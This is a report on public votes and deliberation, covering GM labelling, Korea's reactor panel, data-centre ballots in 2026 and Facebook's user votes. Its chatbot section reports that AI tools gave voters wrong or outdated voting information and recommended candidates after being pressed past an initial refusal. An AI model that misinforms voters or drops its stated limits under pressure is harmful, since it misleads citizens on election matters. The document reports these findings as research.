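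*Lessons from the California GM Labeling Proposition*, by Zilberman, Kaplan and colleagues, also contrasts the large early lead with the defeat. Part of the explanation may be that the early support was weak, since it is easy to favour a label when a pollster mentions no price. But Californians surveyed before the vote said they would accept food costs up to 13.8% higher, on average, in return for mandatory labels. An average American household spent about $6,600 on food that year, so the increase would be roughly $900 a year, more than twice the cost in the No campaign's advertisements. If people had meant what they said, the warning about prices should not have changed many votes. Either they overstated what they would accept because they did not actually have to pay it, or the arguments about lawsuits and odd exemptions changed more votes than the warning about prices.

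A year later, voters in Washington State rejected a similar measure by 51% to 49%. It too had led early, and its opponents had also far outspent its supporters. Having two such cases makes it more likely that the money made a difference.

A well-informed person could have voted no on California's labelling measure, because the main scientific bodies that had reviewed genetically modified foods considered those on sale as safe as other foods. But the No campaign's advertisements were mainly about dog food, lawyers and grocery bills, so people they persuaded could have cast a defensible vote without learning much about genetic modification. California never adopted its own labels, but in 2016 Congress passed a national disclosure rule that overrides state labelling laws and lets companies use a scannable code in place of words.

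### South Korea: 471 people and two reactors

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in May 2017 after promising to cancel Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors near Busan. By then the state nuclear company had done more than a quarter of the work. Moon referred the decision to an independent commission and promised to respect its recommendation. The company suspended construction for three months, at an expected cost of about 100 billion won, or $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. That is about $187,000 per panel member, but a small amount compared with the price of two reactors.

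The commission's pollsters telephoned 20,006 people. Nearly 6,000 were willing to take part, and the pollsters drew 500 of them at random in proportions that matched the public by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Participedia, an online database of public participation, records that 478 came to the orientation on 16 September and 471 stayed to the end.

Members received a 70-page sourcebook. The commission wrote the first two chapters, on the procedure and on nuclear power's science and history in Korea. The main organisations on each side wrote a chapter making their case. Members also watched online lectures. From 13 to 15 October they met to hear and question experts from both camps and to talk in groups of about ten.

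The commission tested the members with eight factual questions. They got an average of 2.8 right at the orientation, 4.8 when they arrived for the final weekend and 6.0 at the end. More than half of the improvement came before the members had deliberated together, which suggests that the reading and lectures added at least as much to their factual knowledge as the discussion did.

The commission asked for opinions on the reactors in three of its four surveys, and at the end it also asked members to choose one side or the other:

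| Survey | Resume construction | Stop for good | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, August–September (20,006 people) | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, 13 October (panel) | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, 15 October (panel) | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final choice, 15 October (panel) | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Kim Ji-hyung, the commission's chair, said that members became increasingly convinced that construction should resume, and that many in their 20s and 30s changed their views (Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). The 19-point gap was well outside the survey's 3.5-point margin of error and larger than many people had expected.

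The result should have been less surprising after the first survey, in which resumption led by 57% to 43% among people who already had an opinion. By the end, it led by 59.5% to 40.5%. The deliberation left far fewer people undecided but barely changed the balance between the two sides. Both gained supporters, and the undecided split in nearly the same proportions as everyone else. If many younger members moved towards resumption, a fair number of others must have ended up against it.

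No comparison group of similar people answered the same surveys without reading the sourcebook or attending the weekend, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from either. Members also gave their final answers soon after the closing presentations and may have given those presentations too much weight. The jury theorem requires members' errors to be independent, and theirs were not, because everyone had studied the same book. Letting each side write a chapter was a sensible precaution against a slanted briefing, but it cannot correct an error that both sides made.

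A smaller Korean panel of residents near the Wolseong nuclear plant learned about as quickly in 2020, when it considered whether to expand the plant's storage for spent fuel. Over three surveys, the share of correct answers rose from 60.7% to 84.8% on nuclear fuel and from 45.5% to 86.9% on the storage method, according to Asia Economy's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown... Reexamination Committee "81.4% Support Expansion"*. Of 48 people who were unsure at the start, 35 ended up in favour of expansion. The figures come from the committee that ran the exercise.

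### What Moon's government did

Moon's office accepted the Shin-Kori recommendation at once, although Aju Daily described it as a blow to the president's plan to give up nuclear power. Construction resumed within days. The regulator licensed the first of the two reactors, by then called Saeul 3, at the end of 2025.

No law required Moon to convene the panel or follow its decision, so the outcome is fairly good evidence that a government can bind itself to a citizens' panel and keep its word when the panel decides against it. A less flattering reading, which may also be true, is that the panel gave Moon a way out of an expensive campaign promise. Cancelling the reactors would have meant writing off about 1.6 trillion won, and it was easier to let 471 citizens reject the promise than to break it himself.

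The panel was also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce it, 35.5% to keep it at the same level and 9.7% to expand it. Supporters of nuclear power complained that this question went beyond the commission's task. Moon used the answer to justify cancelling reactors still being planned, and the next president, Yoon Suk Yeol, reversed that policy in 2022. The decision about two named reactors lasted longer than the policy based on the general preference, much as in the European votes.

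One result of the 2017 reactor panel is a group of ordinary citizens who have inspected the construction and proposed improvements since 2018. Kim Yong-woo of Asia Economy reported on the inauguration of its fifth group of members. Such a follow-up body is a cheap and useful addition to a citizens' panel, even if its members are new.

### Voting like the well informed

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia tested whether apparently ignorant voters can still vote as they would if they knew more. The question matters because a country cannot send its whole electorate on a three-day course. Lupia studied California's November 1988 ballot, which had five competing initiatives on insurance. Most were long and technical, and insurers, lawyers and consumer groups took different sides.

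Lupia surveyed 339 people in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Some could answer detailed questions about the initiatives. Those who could not, but knew which measures the insurance industry supported, voted much like this best-informed group. Those who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

A driver might believe that insurers support a measure only if it will raise their profits at drivers' expense. That driver can vote against any measure the insurers support without reading the legal text. This works only if the driver knows who is behind the measure and is roughly right about what they want. In 1988 the insurers spent more than $60 million, and the only initiative to pass was one they opposed, from a consumer group.

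A reanalysis of Lupia's original data, on the research blog jbroad, found that the scoring gave people higher marks for leaving questions blank, so some of the "informed" voters may just have skipped questions. According to the reanalysis, the survey also did not test the kind of knowledge that an informed vote requires. That problem is hard to avoid, because it is unclear which facts matter. In 2008, Californians who knew the facts that researchers asked about Proposition 7, a renewable energy initiative, were no better at voting in line with their own preferences than those who did not. Part of the apparent gap between informed and uninformed voters may therefore be a difference in quiz performance.

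### When the sponsor is hidden or the experts disagree

Proposition 37 does not fit the theory easily. California law required the No campaign to name its largest donors in its advertisements, so voters had much the same cue as in 1988, yet many moved towards the industry's side. Perhaps they did not read the donors' names. They may also have been unsure whether their interests and the food companies' were opposed, since a company that warns of higher prices might be right even if it is protecting its profits.

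Sponsors whose names have appeared on screen can learn to hide them. In Washington's 2013 campaign, the Grocery Manufacturers Association collected money from food companies and donated $11 million in its own name, which kept their brands out of the public record. The state's attorney general sued, and the association published the companies' names less than three weeks before the vote. A court fined the association $18 million three years after the result, too late to inform voters.

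Voters can also rely on experts as a shortcut, but this helps little when both sides have one. In the official voter guide for Proposition 37, recorded in *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012), a paediatrician wrote the argument in favour and a member of the National Academy of Sciences wrote the argument against. To follow the scientists, a voter would have had to find out how many agreed with each author. Most scientists were on one side of the debate over genetically modified food, but specialists are much more divided on the risk from superintelligence.

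Voters would also find it harder to use the industry's position as a cue on frontier AI. In 1988 they could treat the insurers as more or less one interest. When the head of one AI company calls for a slowdown, a voter may see it as a candid warning from someone with firsthand knowledge of the technology or as an attempt to hold back competitors, and these readings would lead to opposite votes.

### Oregon: a small panel informs everyone else

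In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (2014), the political scientist John Gastil argues that voters need the conclusions of people like themselves who have studied the measure as a better shortcut. Oregon has tried this since 2010 through its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which about two dozen voters who mirror the electorate spend five days studying a single ballot measure and questioning campaigners and independent experts. They then write a one-page statement of the key facts and the best arguments on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

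*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* tested one such statement, on a measure to lengthen sentences for some crimes. In an online experiment, people who read the statement knew more about the issue, weighed the values at stake differently and changed how they intended to vote. The panel had opposed the measure by 21 to 3, but Oregon's voters approved it by 57% to 43%. The statement could influence only those who read it, and many voters never opened that page of the pamphlet.

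The evidence about knowledge is stronger because it covers more cases. In *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018, with 10,872 registered voters and 67,120 scored answers. Reading the panel's guide improved voters' knowledge of the policy, more so among people who already had faith in deliberation. The researchers found little sign that readers accepted only the facts that suited their side. Scholars Strategy Network reports that, in a 2016 survey, large majorities of readers intended to share what they had learned, often even when it weighed against their own vote.

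Participants in these experiments were given the guide, but real voters have to find it among everything else on offer. The effects on knowledge are therefore probably close to the most a review could achieve, and its influence on an actual result is likely to be smaller. A review is still cheap compared with a television campaign, and it works whether or not the sponsors are visible. It would suit a ballot on AI fairly well, though choosing the independent experts would be harder than for a ballot on prison sentences.

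### Asking a chatbot

Voters who do not read a pamphlet may still ask a chatbot about their ballot. California alone had 14 propositions in November 2026, and Marketplace tested three chatbots on them in *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a lower figure from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, in which 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections. Part of the difference is that the AP-NORC figures include people who planned to use AI but may not have done so.

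AI tools' answers to voters' questions were often good and sometimes badly wrong. The largest test, for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, has collected more than 150,000 answers from seven AI tools. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The tools failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its developer interface. The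 non-profit said it had compared results from that interface with results from the ordinary website and found them similar.

Other tests found similar problems. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) judged 29% of answers to its general English questions incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, though ISD chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan 2026), the Washington Post tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. When millions of people consult a few chatbots that rely on the same faulty pages, they can share the same mistakes, which a larger electorate cannot cancel out.

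A separate worry is that chatbots suggest candidates to voters, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes how NPR's reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots refused at first to recommend anyone. After two or three more prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, four of them gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider, but none gave the independent a list. Anthropic said that such requests made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September.

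A list that matches candidates to a voter's stated views could be a good shortcut if the matching were reliable, but an experiment during Japan's general election in February 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it is. According to Stanford APARC, an Asia-Pacific research centre, five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although it was not the only party on the left. Chatbots can also be persuasive when somebody sets them up to be. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that in one experiment a brief conversation with a trained chatbot was about four times as persuasive as a traditional television advertisement.

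These tests mostly concerned candidates and voting rules. On a ballot about frontier AI, a voter who asked ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for advice would be consulting the product of a company with a large stake in the result. The voter would at least know which company made the product, but could not easily tell whether the company's interests had affected the answer.

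## US local ballots on data centres in 2026

In 2026, residents of dozens of American towns voted on data centres. Most of these votes were binding, and they are among the first binding public votes on a physical input to AI. No electorate has yet voted on whether companies may build frontier AI.

A data centre is a building that houses computers, with the electricity supply and cooling they need. AI companies use the largest ones to train models, which can take many thousands of chips months, and then to run the finished models for customers. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that if ballot measures restrict construction, the effects on AI capacity "could be substantial".

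### How a data centre gets onto a ballot

A question about data centres can reach a local ballot by three main routes. Residents can collect signatures for a new rule. They can petition against a council decision, which then takes effect only if voters confirm it. The council can also put a question to voters itself, as Boulder City, Nevada, did when it asked whether to allow data centres in part of a nearby valley.

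A local petition may need only a few hundred or a few thousand signatures. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that opponents of a $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 valid signatures and filed 1,529. A statewide vote is much harder to get. Another Ohio group wanted to amend the state constitution to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. It had about three months to collect 413,487 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's counties, according to Ohio State University's Farm Office. The proposal did not make the November ballot. Reason found no statewide data centre measure in the country.

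Officials and judges kept some local questions off the ballot too. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A Missouri judge ruled that voters in Independence could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data centre ordinance they considered too weak. The council repealed it, which cancelled the vote, and the mayor said the council could re-enact it at the next meeting.

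### The results of 3 November

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that day, 21 of them in Ohio. They favoured limits on data centres in 40, by the count of Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The legal force of those 40 results varies a great deal:

| Effect of the result | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
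| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centres only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Refusal to open particular land to data centres | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4), Boulder City, Nevada |
| Rejection of a village's negotiating terms with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |
| Voter approval required for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin |
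| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Financial guarantee from developers who want certain tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Non-binding opinion against data centres | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

Thirty-one of the results were binding, and 20 of those were bans or moratoriums. Some coverage made the results sound stronger than they were. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Mother Jones article saying that voters had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities everywhere except in one town. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted against data centres, but the city council can still approve one.

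Voters approved 27 measures and rejected 13. Majorities voted yes when a measure restricted data centres and no when it favoured them. The tendency of unsure voters to vote no, which may have hurt California's food-label measure, therefore cannot explain these results.

### Before and after November

All six earlier votes in 2026 also favoured limits. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for large tax incremental districts, in which a city uses the extra property tax from new development to pay for that development's infrastructure. The rule came too late to apply to Oracle's $15 billion campus, which is under construction in the city. In August, 87% of voters in the Wisconsin village of Wrightstown opposed data centres in an advisory vote. They had learned that local leaders were in preliminary talks with a developer.

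On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, upheld bonds for a data centre, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. This was the first defeat for opponents after November. The city council had agreed in July to issue up to $55 billion in bonds, and residents had collected 425 signatures against each of two ordinances. Under such a scheme, the city typically owns the property on paper and leases it to the company, which repays the bonds and makes an agreed payment in place of property tax.

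According to Platt, opposition to the Clarksville data centre started only after the developers began clearing trees. The ballot covered only the financing, and construction had begun months before the vote. A no vote might therefore have lost the city its payments without removing the building, so even opponents had a good reason to vote yes.

So far this year, 46 of 49 results have favoured limits on data centres. Two more votes are due in December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium. The town's board has lowered the moratorium's size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the size of a large house. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on whether to ban data centres that use 25 megawatts or more. Both measures need a simple majority to pass.

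### Trenton, Ohio: a ban during construction

Issue 17 in Trenton, a city of about 13,000 people north of Cincinnati, limits new data centres to 25 megawatts, the same limit as in the failed statewide proposal. That is enough power for the computers of a bank or hospital group, or for just over 10,000 AI chips. The largest training sites have hundreds of thousands of chips, so in practice the cap bans frontier AI facilities but still allows small data centres.

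The measure passed by 80% to 20%, according to Knobel (2026), in *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, reports that the result blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data centre.

The vote's effect on a second project, which the property company Prologis was already building, is much less clear. The matter was back before city leaders two days after the vote, and Shakur (2026) describes it as unresolved in *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger*. When developers have obtained their permits and started work, American courts often protect them from later rule changes, so the project's fate may depend heavily on what counts as a "new" data centre.

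Austria's 1978 ballot question named the Zwentendorf plant, so nobody could argue afterwards about whether the result applied to it. A general rule such as Trenton's covers projects that nobody has proposed yet, but people can still dispute whether it applies to the project that probably caused most of the anger.

### Janesville, Wisconsin: the right to a later vote

The city of Janesville owns the empty site where General Motors made vehicles from 1919 to 2008. In February 2026 the council was considering a plan from a developer, Viridian Partners, for eleven buildings that would draw 800 megawatts, enough to power well over half a million average American homes. Ballotpedia puts the estimated cost at $8 billion.

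Opponents organised as No Janesville Data Center put a rule on the ballot requiring the city to hold a referendum before it may sell, lease or approve development of the site, if the total cost exceeds $450 million. The rule does not ban data centres, but if voters reject a plan, any new one needs another referendum. The measure passed with 62.8% of the vote (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*).

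Viridian's plan had collapsed before the vote. Many residents had felt the city was slow to respond to their concerns about the data centre. Cathy Erdman, who campaigned for the measure, said it makes local government "more accountable to the citizens".

Business groups objected that the rule applies to a car factory as much as to a data centre, on a site that already needs a $30 million clean-up. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce added that a compulsory referendum creates uncertainty and can drive investors elsewhere. This is a fair point, since a company could spend years on a plan and have it rejected in a single vote. Grove City's Issue 28 is similarly broad. Although its sponsors designed it to stop data centres, it requires a vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day (Geniusz, 2026, *Grove City approves Issue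 28 to force votes on developments*).

Unlike a ban, though, a rule of this kind lets voters judge a particular proposal, with a known developer, price and water supply, and gives the developer a reason to offer the town better terms. But a developer needs to win only once and, like the nuclear industry, can afford several campaigns.

### The town that said no to more review

Harwood, North Dakota, a city of about 800 residents, was the one exception on 3 November. Its proposed amendment would have required an independent review of a large project's technical information, a public hearing, and written findings with evidence before the city could approve the project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

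That headline probably goes too far. The amendment would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital was already developing there, and the mayor, who opposed the amendment, denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres. The amendment was the only limit that voters rejected that day, and it was one of the mildest. Its supporters blamed the campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026). It may also be harder to excite people about a review procedure than about a ban.

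### Power bills or superintelligence?

The reported motives are mostly local. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Residents of Harwood had raised concerns about noise, water, air quality, traffic and the loss of small-town character. Stephanie Justice of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation thought many voters were angry that they had learned about projects "way after the fact". None of these accounts presents the danger of losing control of AI as a main motive.

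One poll that might seem to contradict them combined AI and data centres in one question. Miller relays a Washington Post report that more than half of midterm voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Somebody worried only about an electricity bill and somebody worried only about superintelligence could both have said yes.

In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted no on a question that mentioned data centres "to power artificial intelligence technology". Four townships in the same state asked about data centre development in general, and between 74% and 83% voted no. The similar results may suggest that AI itself was not the main objection. The comparison is rough, however, because the places and projects differed, and by late 2026 most people presumably knew what the buildings were for.

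The measures' wording also fits the local explanation better. Grove City's limits are on land, electricity and water, and would apply equally to a steelworks. None of the measures in Ballotpedia's summary distinguishes a data centre that trains frontier models from one that stores photographs. This is only weak evidence of what voters cared about, because drafters may have preferred physical limits for a legal reason: a city has clear authority over land use and hardly any over AI research.

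The figure of 40 out of 41 is also not representative of national opinion. Many of these places voted because a developer had arrived and residents had organised against it. Towns that welcomed a data centre, or never heard from a developer, had little reason to hold a vote. The national polls that found majorities for slowing AI down are better evidence of national opinion, even though their wording differs.

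Local votes are fairly well suited to decisions about data centres, though opposition to nearby building is sometimes dismissed as selfish. Residents bear the noise and the demand on their water supply, while most of the benefit goes to users and shareholders elsewhere. They can also see much of what they are voting on. In a town where 430 people vote, each voter is far more likely to decide the result than in a national referendum, and so has more reason to study the question.

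### A local vote on a global technology

The same features make local ballots a poor way to control AI. The United States has more than 35,000 municipalities and townships, so twenty bans and moratoriums cover a tiny part of the country, and a company that loses one site can look for another. If Amazon builds its data centre in the next county, Trenton's residents will avoid the noise and traffic. They can still use the models that run there, and they will face the same risk if one of them is dangerous.

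Whether displacement counts as failure therefore depends on the aim. It is a success for somebody who wanted to protect a well, but it does nothing to slow down superintelligence and could make matters worse if construction moves to a country where American regulators have no authority.

Local limits could still slow AI development somewhat if hundreds of towns refused data centres. A large data centre needs land, water and above all a strong grid connection, and suitable sites are limited, so companies would have to pay more and wait longer. But each town would have decided about its own land, so nobody would have chosen the slowdown or its size.

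A vote by a larger area would reduce this mismatch. Ohio's proposed amendment would have stopped companies from moving between towns in the state, though not from moving to Indiana. A national limit would also cover Indiana but, like Italy's votes against nuclear power, would not apply in other countries.

### Who can overrule the town

Local voters have only the powers their state gives them, and the state can take many of those back. In November 2014, 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, approved a ban on fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid. The following spring, the state legislature removed cities' power to impose such bans, and Denton repealed its ban within eight months of the vote.

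Ohio also has a precedent. In 2015 its supreme court ruled that the city of Munroe Falls could not use its ordinances to obstruct a state-licensed oil and gas well. The court relied on a state law that gives the state sole authority over such wells. A similar law on data centres could undo much of what Ohio's towns decided in November, although legislators who passed one would face the same voters at the next election.

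State governments can also block statewide limits while leaving local ones in place. After Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres, communities turned to ballot measures, as MultiState describes. Four of the November votes were in Maine.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to draft a law overriding state rules on AI. The order excluded state rules on data centre infrastructure from the proposed override, apart from general permitting reforms, so it was less of a threat to these ballots than to state laws about AI models. Congress could still pass a broader override. The federal government has also offered some of its own land for data centres, and town zoning rules have little effect there.

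### California's AI initiatives

California could have held a vote on AI itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a state law could regulate the companies directly, and they could not avoid it by building their data centres in another town.

In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot initiative to restrict the chatbots companies may offer children. OpenAI filed a milder rival initiative in December. If two conflicting measures both pass in California, the one with more yes votes prevails, so a company can use a rival measure to defeat a stricter one even when the public wants regulation. In January 2026 the two sponsors merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

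The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures, but they dropped the drive and took their ideas to the state legislature. Sponsors in California often use initiatives this way, and they may withdraw one before it qualifies for the ballot. The threat of a public vote gives them bargaining power with legislators, and a bill is cheaper than a campaign and easier to amend later than a ballot measure. But the public has no part in the bargaining, even though the threat depends on its vote.

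Critics of OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company proposed a separate initiative to create a state body with the power to reverse such restructurings, but it did not reach the ballot either. Collecting half a million signatures usually requires paid workers and costs several million dollars. OpenAI can easily afford that, but most of its critics would struggle to raise it.

The first proposal concerned children's use of existing AI products, and the second concerned one company's legal structure. Neither would have let Californians vote on whether companies should build more capable AI, or how fast. A frontier AI company helped write the first proposal and later helped decide not to put it to a vote.

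## Facebook's user votes, 2009–2012

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let its users vote on its terms of use. By the last vote it had more than a billion users, about as many as ChatGPT has now. The votes are therefore the closest precedent in size for asking an AI company's users to help set its rules.

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it keep using people's material after they had closed their accounts. Users and privacy groups protested, and the company backed down. On 26 February, Facebook (2009) announced that users would comment and vote on two replacement documents, and then on later changes to them. The scheme did not cover decisions about products.

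### From comment to binding vote

A change to the terms went through up to three steps:

1. Facebook posted the proposed change and invited comments, originally for 30 days but later sometimes for only seven.
2. If more than 7,000 users commented, the company held a vote, which usually lasted a week. By 2012 the rule specified "substantive" comments.
3. If more than 30% of active users voted, the result bound the company. Otherwise it was advisory.

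An active user was anyone who had logged in during the previous 30 days, as Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos explain in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, the main study of the scheme. They count twelve proposals. The first went straight to a vote, and only two of the other eleven drew enough comments to trigger one.

Users could block a change only if a majority voted against it and turnout reached 30%. If turnout was lower, Facebook could adopt the change whatever the result. Most quorum rules instead keep the existing policy in place when turnout is too low.

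Before the first vote, five computer scientists at Cambridge University called the plan "democracy theatre" and thought the 30% threshold was probably unrealistic (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009, *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*). They also objected that Facebook would write the options, decide how prominently to advertise the ballot and define who counted as active.

### The three votes

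| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | 900 million | 1.06 billion |
| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Share of users | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Votes needed to bind the company | 60 million | 270 million | 318 million |
| For the company's new documents | 74% | 13% | 12% |
| For the existing documents | 26% | 87% | 88% |
| What Facebook did | Adopted the new documents | Adopted the new documents | Adopted the new documents |

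The user numbers are rounded, and the threshold depends on which count one uses. For June 2012, Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* puts the threshold at 253.5 million votes, based on 845 million monthly users.

In 2009 most voters supported Facebook's new documents, which resulted from the protest and replaced almost 40 pages of legal language with fewer than six. Facebook adopted them although the vote was not binding. According to Raphael's *Facebook's Terms and the Future*, general counsel Ted Ullyot said the company would "consider lowering" the 30% turnout threshold, but it was unchanged three years later.

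Campaigners forced the vote of June 2012. Europe versus Facebook, a group run by the Austrian law student Max Schrems, urged people to comment on proposed changes to the privacy policy. *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012), by the American privacy group EPIC, reports 10,500 comments in English and 30,000 on the German version of the page.

On 21 November 2012, the day before Thanksgiving, Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, which forced one last vote from 3 to 10 December. The ballot question was "Which documents should govern the Facebook site?", and users could choose the proposed documents or the existing ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (2012). The proposed documents combined the end of voting with new message filters and rules on sharing data with companies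 Facebook owned, such as Instagram. Many commenters had pasted in a request for a vote on a list of demands from Schrems's campaign, but Facebook did not put those demands on the ballot.

The final count was 589,141 votes for the existing documents and 79,731 for the new ones. Facebook adopted the new ones the next day. To block the change, users would have needed to cast 318 million votes, about 475 times as many as they did. That threshold was slightly more than the population of the United States, and only India has ever held an election with more voters.

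### What Facebook said

Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president of communications and public policy, gave most of the company's reasons. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, which announced the December result, he wrote that Facebook had made "substantial efforts" to tell users about the ballot, by email and in their news feeds, and that less than 1% had voted. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), he argued that triggering votes by the number of comments rewarded quantity over quality.

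The comments partly support this. Engelmann and colleagues used software to sort 5,269 of them by topic and found many copied texts. Some were mock-legal declarations forbidding Facebook to use the poster's data. These had no legal effect and little to do with the proposal. But this objection applies only to the comment threshold that triggered a vote. Facebook could have raised the threshold, collected signatures instead, or enforced its own requirement that comments be substantive.

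The trigger was also harder to reach than the complaint implies, since nine of eleven proposals missed it. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* noted that, as the site grew, 7,000 comments had become too easy a target while a 30% turnout had become harder to reach. In April 2009, about one user in 29,000 had to comment to force a vote, and by December 2012 only about one in 150,000. Over the same period, the number of votes needed to bind the company rose more than fivefold, so votes became easier to force but less likely to be binding.

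Schrage made a better argument in June, when he pointed out in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012) that regulators now held the company to account. Facebook had agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and Ireland's data protection authority had audited it too. Both regulators had powers that users lacked. In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating that settlement.

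### Why so few people voted

Critics blamed the low turnout on poor notice, long documents and a threshold that made voting look pointless. *Your Voice–Your Vote?* (Schaeffer, 2012), written for the Oxford Internet Institute, reported that in June Facebook notified only followers of its governance page. There were about 2 million of them, or 0.2% of users. Everyone else had to hear about the vote from the news or friends.

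The other two votes suggest that notice raised turnout, but left it far below the quorum. Kobie's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that Facebook advertised the 2009 ballot across the site. The share of users who voted was about eight times as high as in June 2012, though the recent row over the terms probably helped as well. Turnout was still only a hundredth of the quorum. In December 2012, when the company says it publicized the vote through email and news feeds, about one user in 1,600 voted. Some users complained that the message had gone to their spam folder or arrived after voting closed. Schrage gave no figure for how many people saw it.

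Facebook knew of a way to increase turnout. During the 2010 congressional elections, it showed most of 61 million American users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted, and researchers credited the experiment with about 340,000 extra votes. Engelmann and colleagues point out that the company used no such method for its own ballots. A gain of the same proportion in December 2012 would have added about six million votes, or 2% of the quorum, though the effect might have been larger because clicking a button is easier than going to a polling station.

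The effect of the documents' length is harder to assess, because the turnout figures do not distinguish people put off by the reading from people who were not interested. Schaeffer put the proposed text in June at 37,000 characters, with no summary of what had changed, so a conscientious voter would have had to read for most of an hour. Hardly anyone would do that for one vote among millions. The length may well have kept people from voting, and it is doubtful that those who voted had compared the two versions.

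Very few users took part, as Facebook said, but the critics were right that no plausible amount of publicity would have raised turnout to the threshold for a binding result. Fake and duplicate accounts made that threshold slightly harder to reach. Facebook told investors in 2012 that about 83 million accounts were duplicates, fakes or wrongly classified, and these alone would have added about 25 million votes to the threshold.

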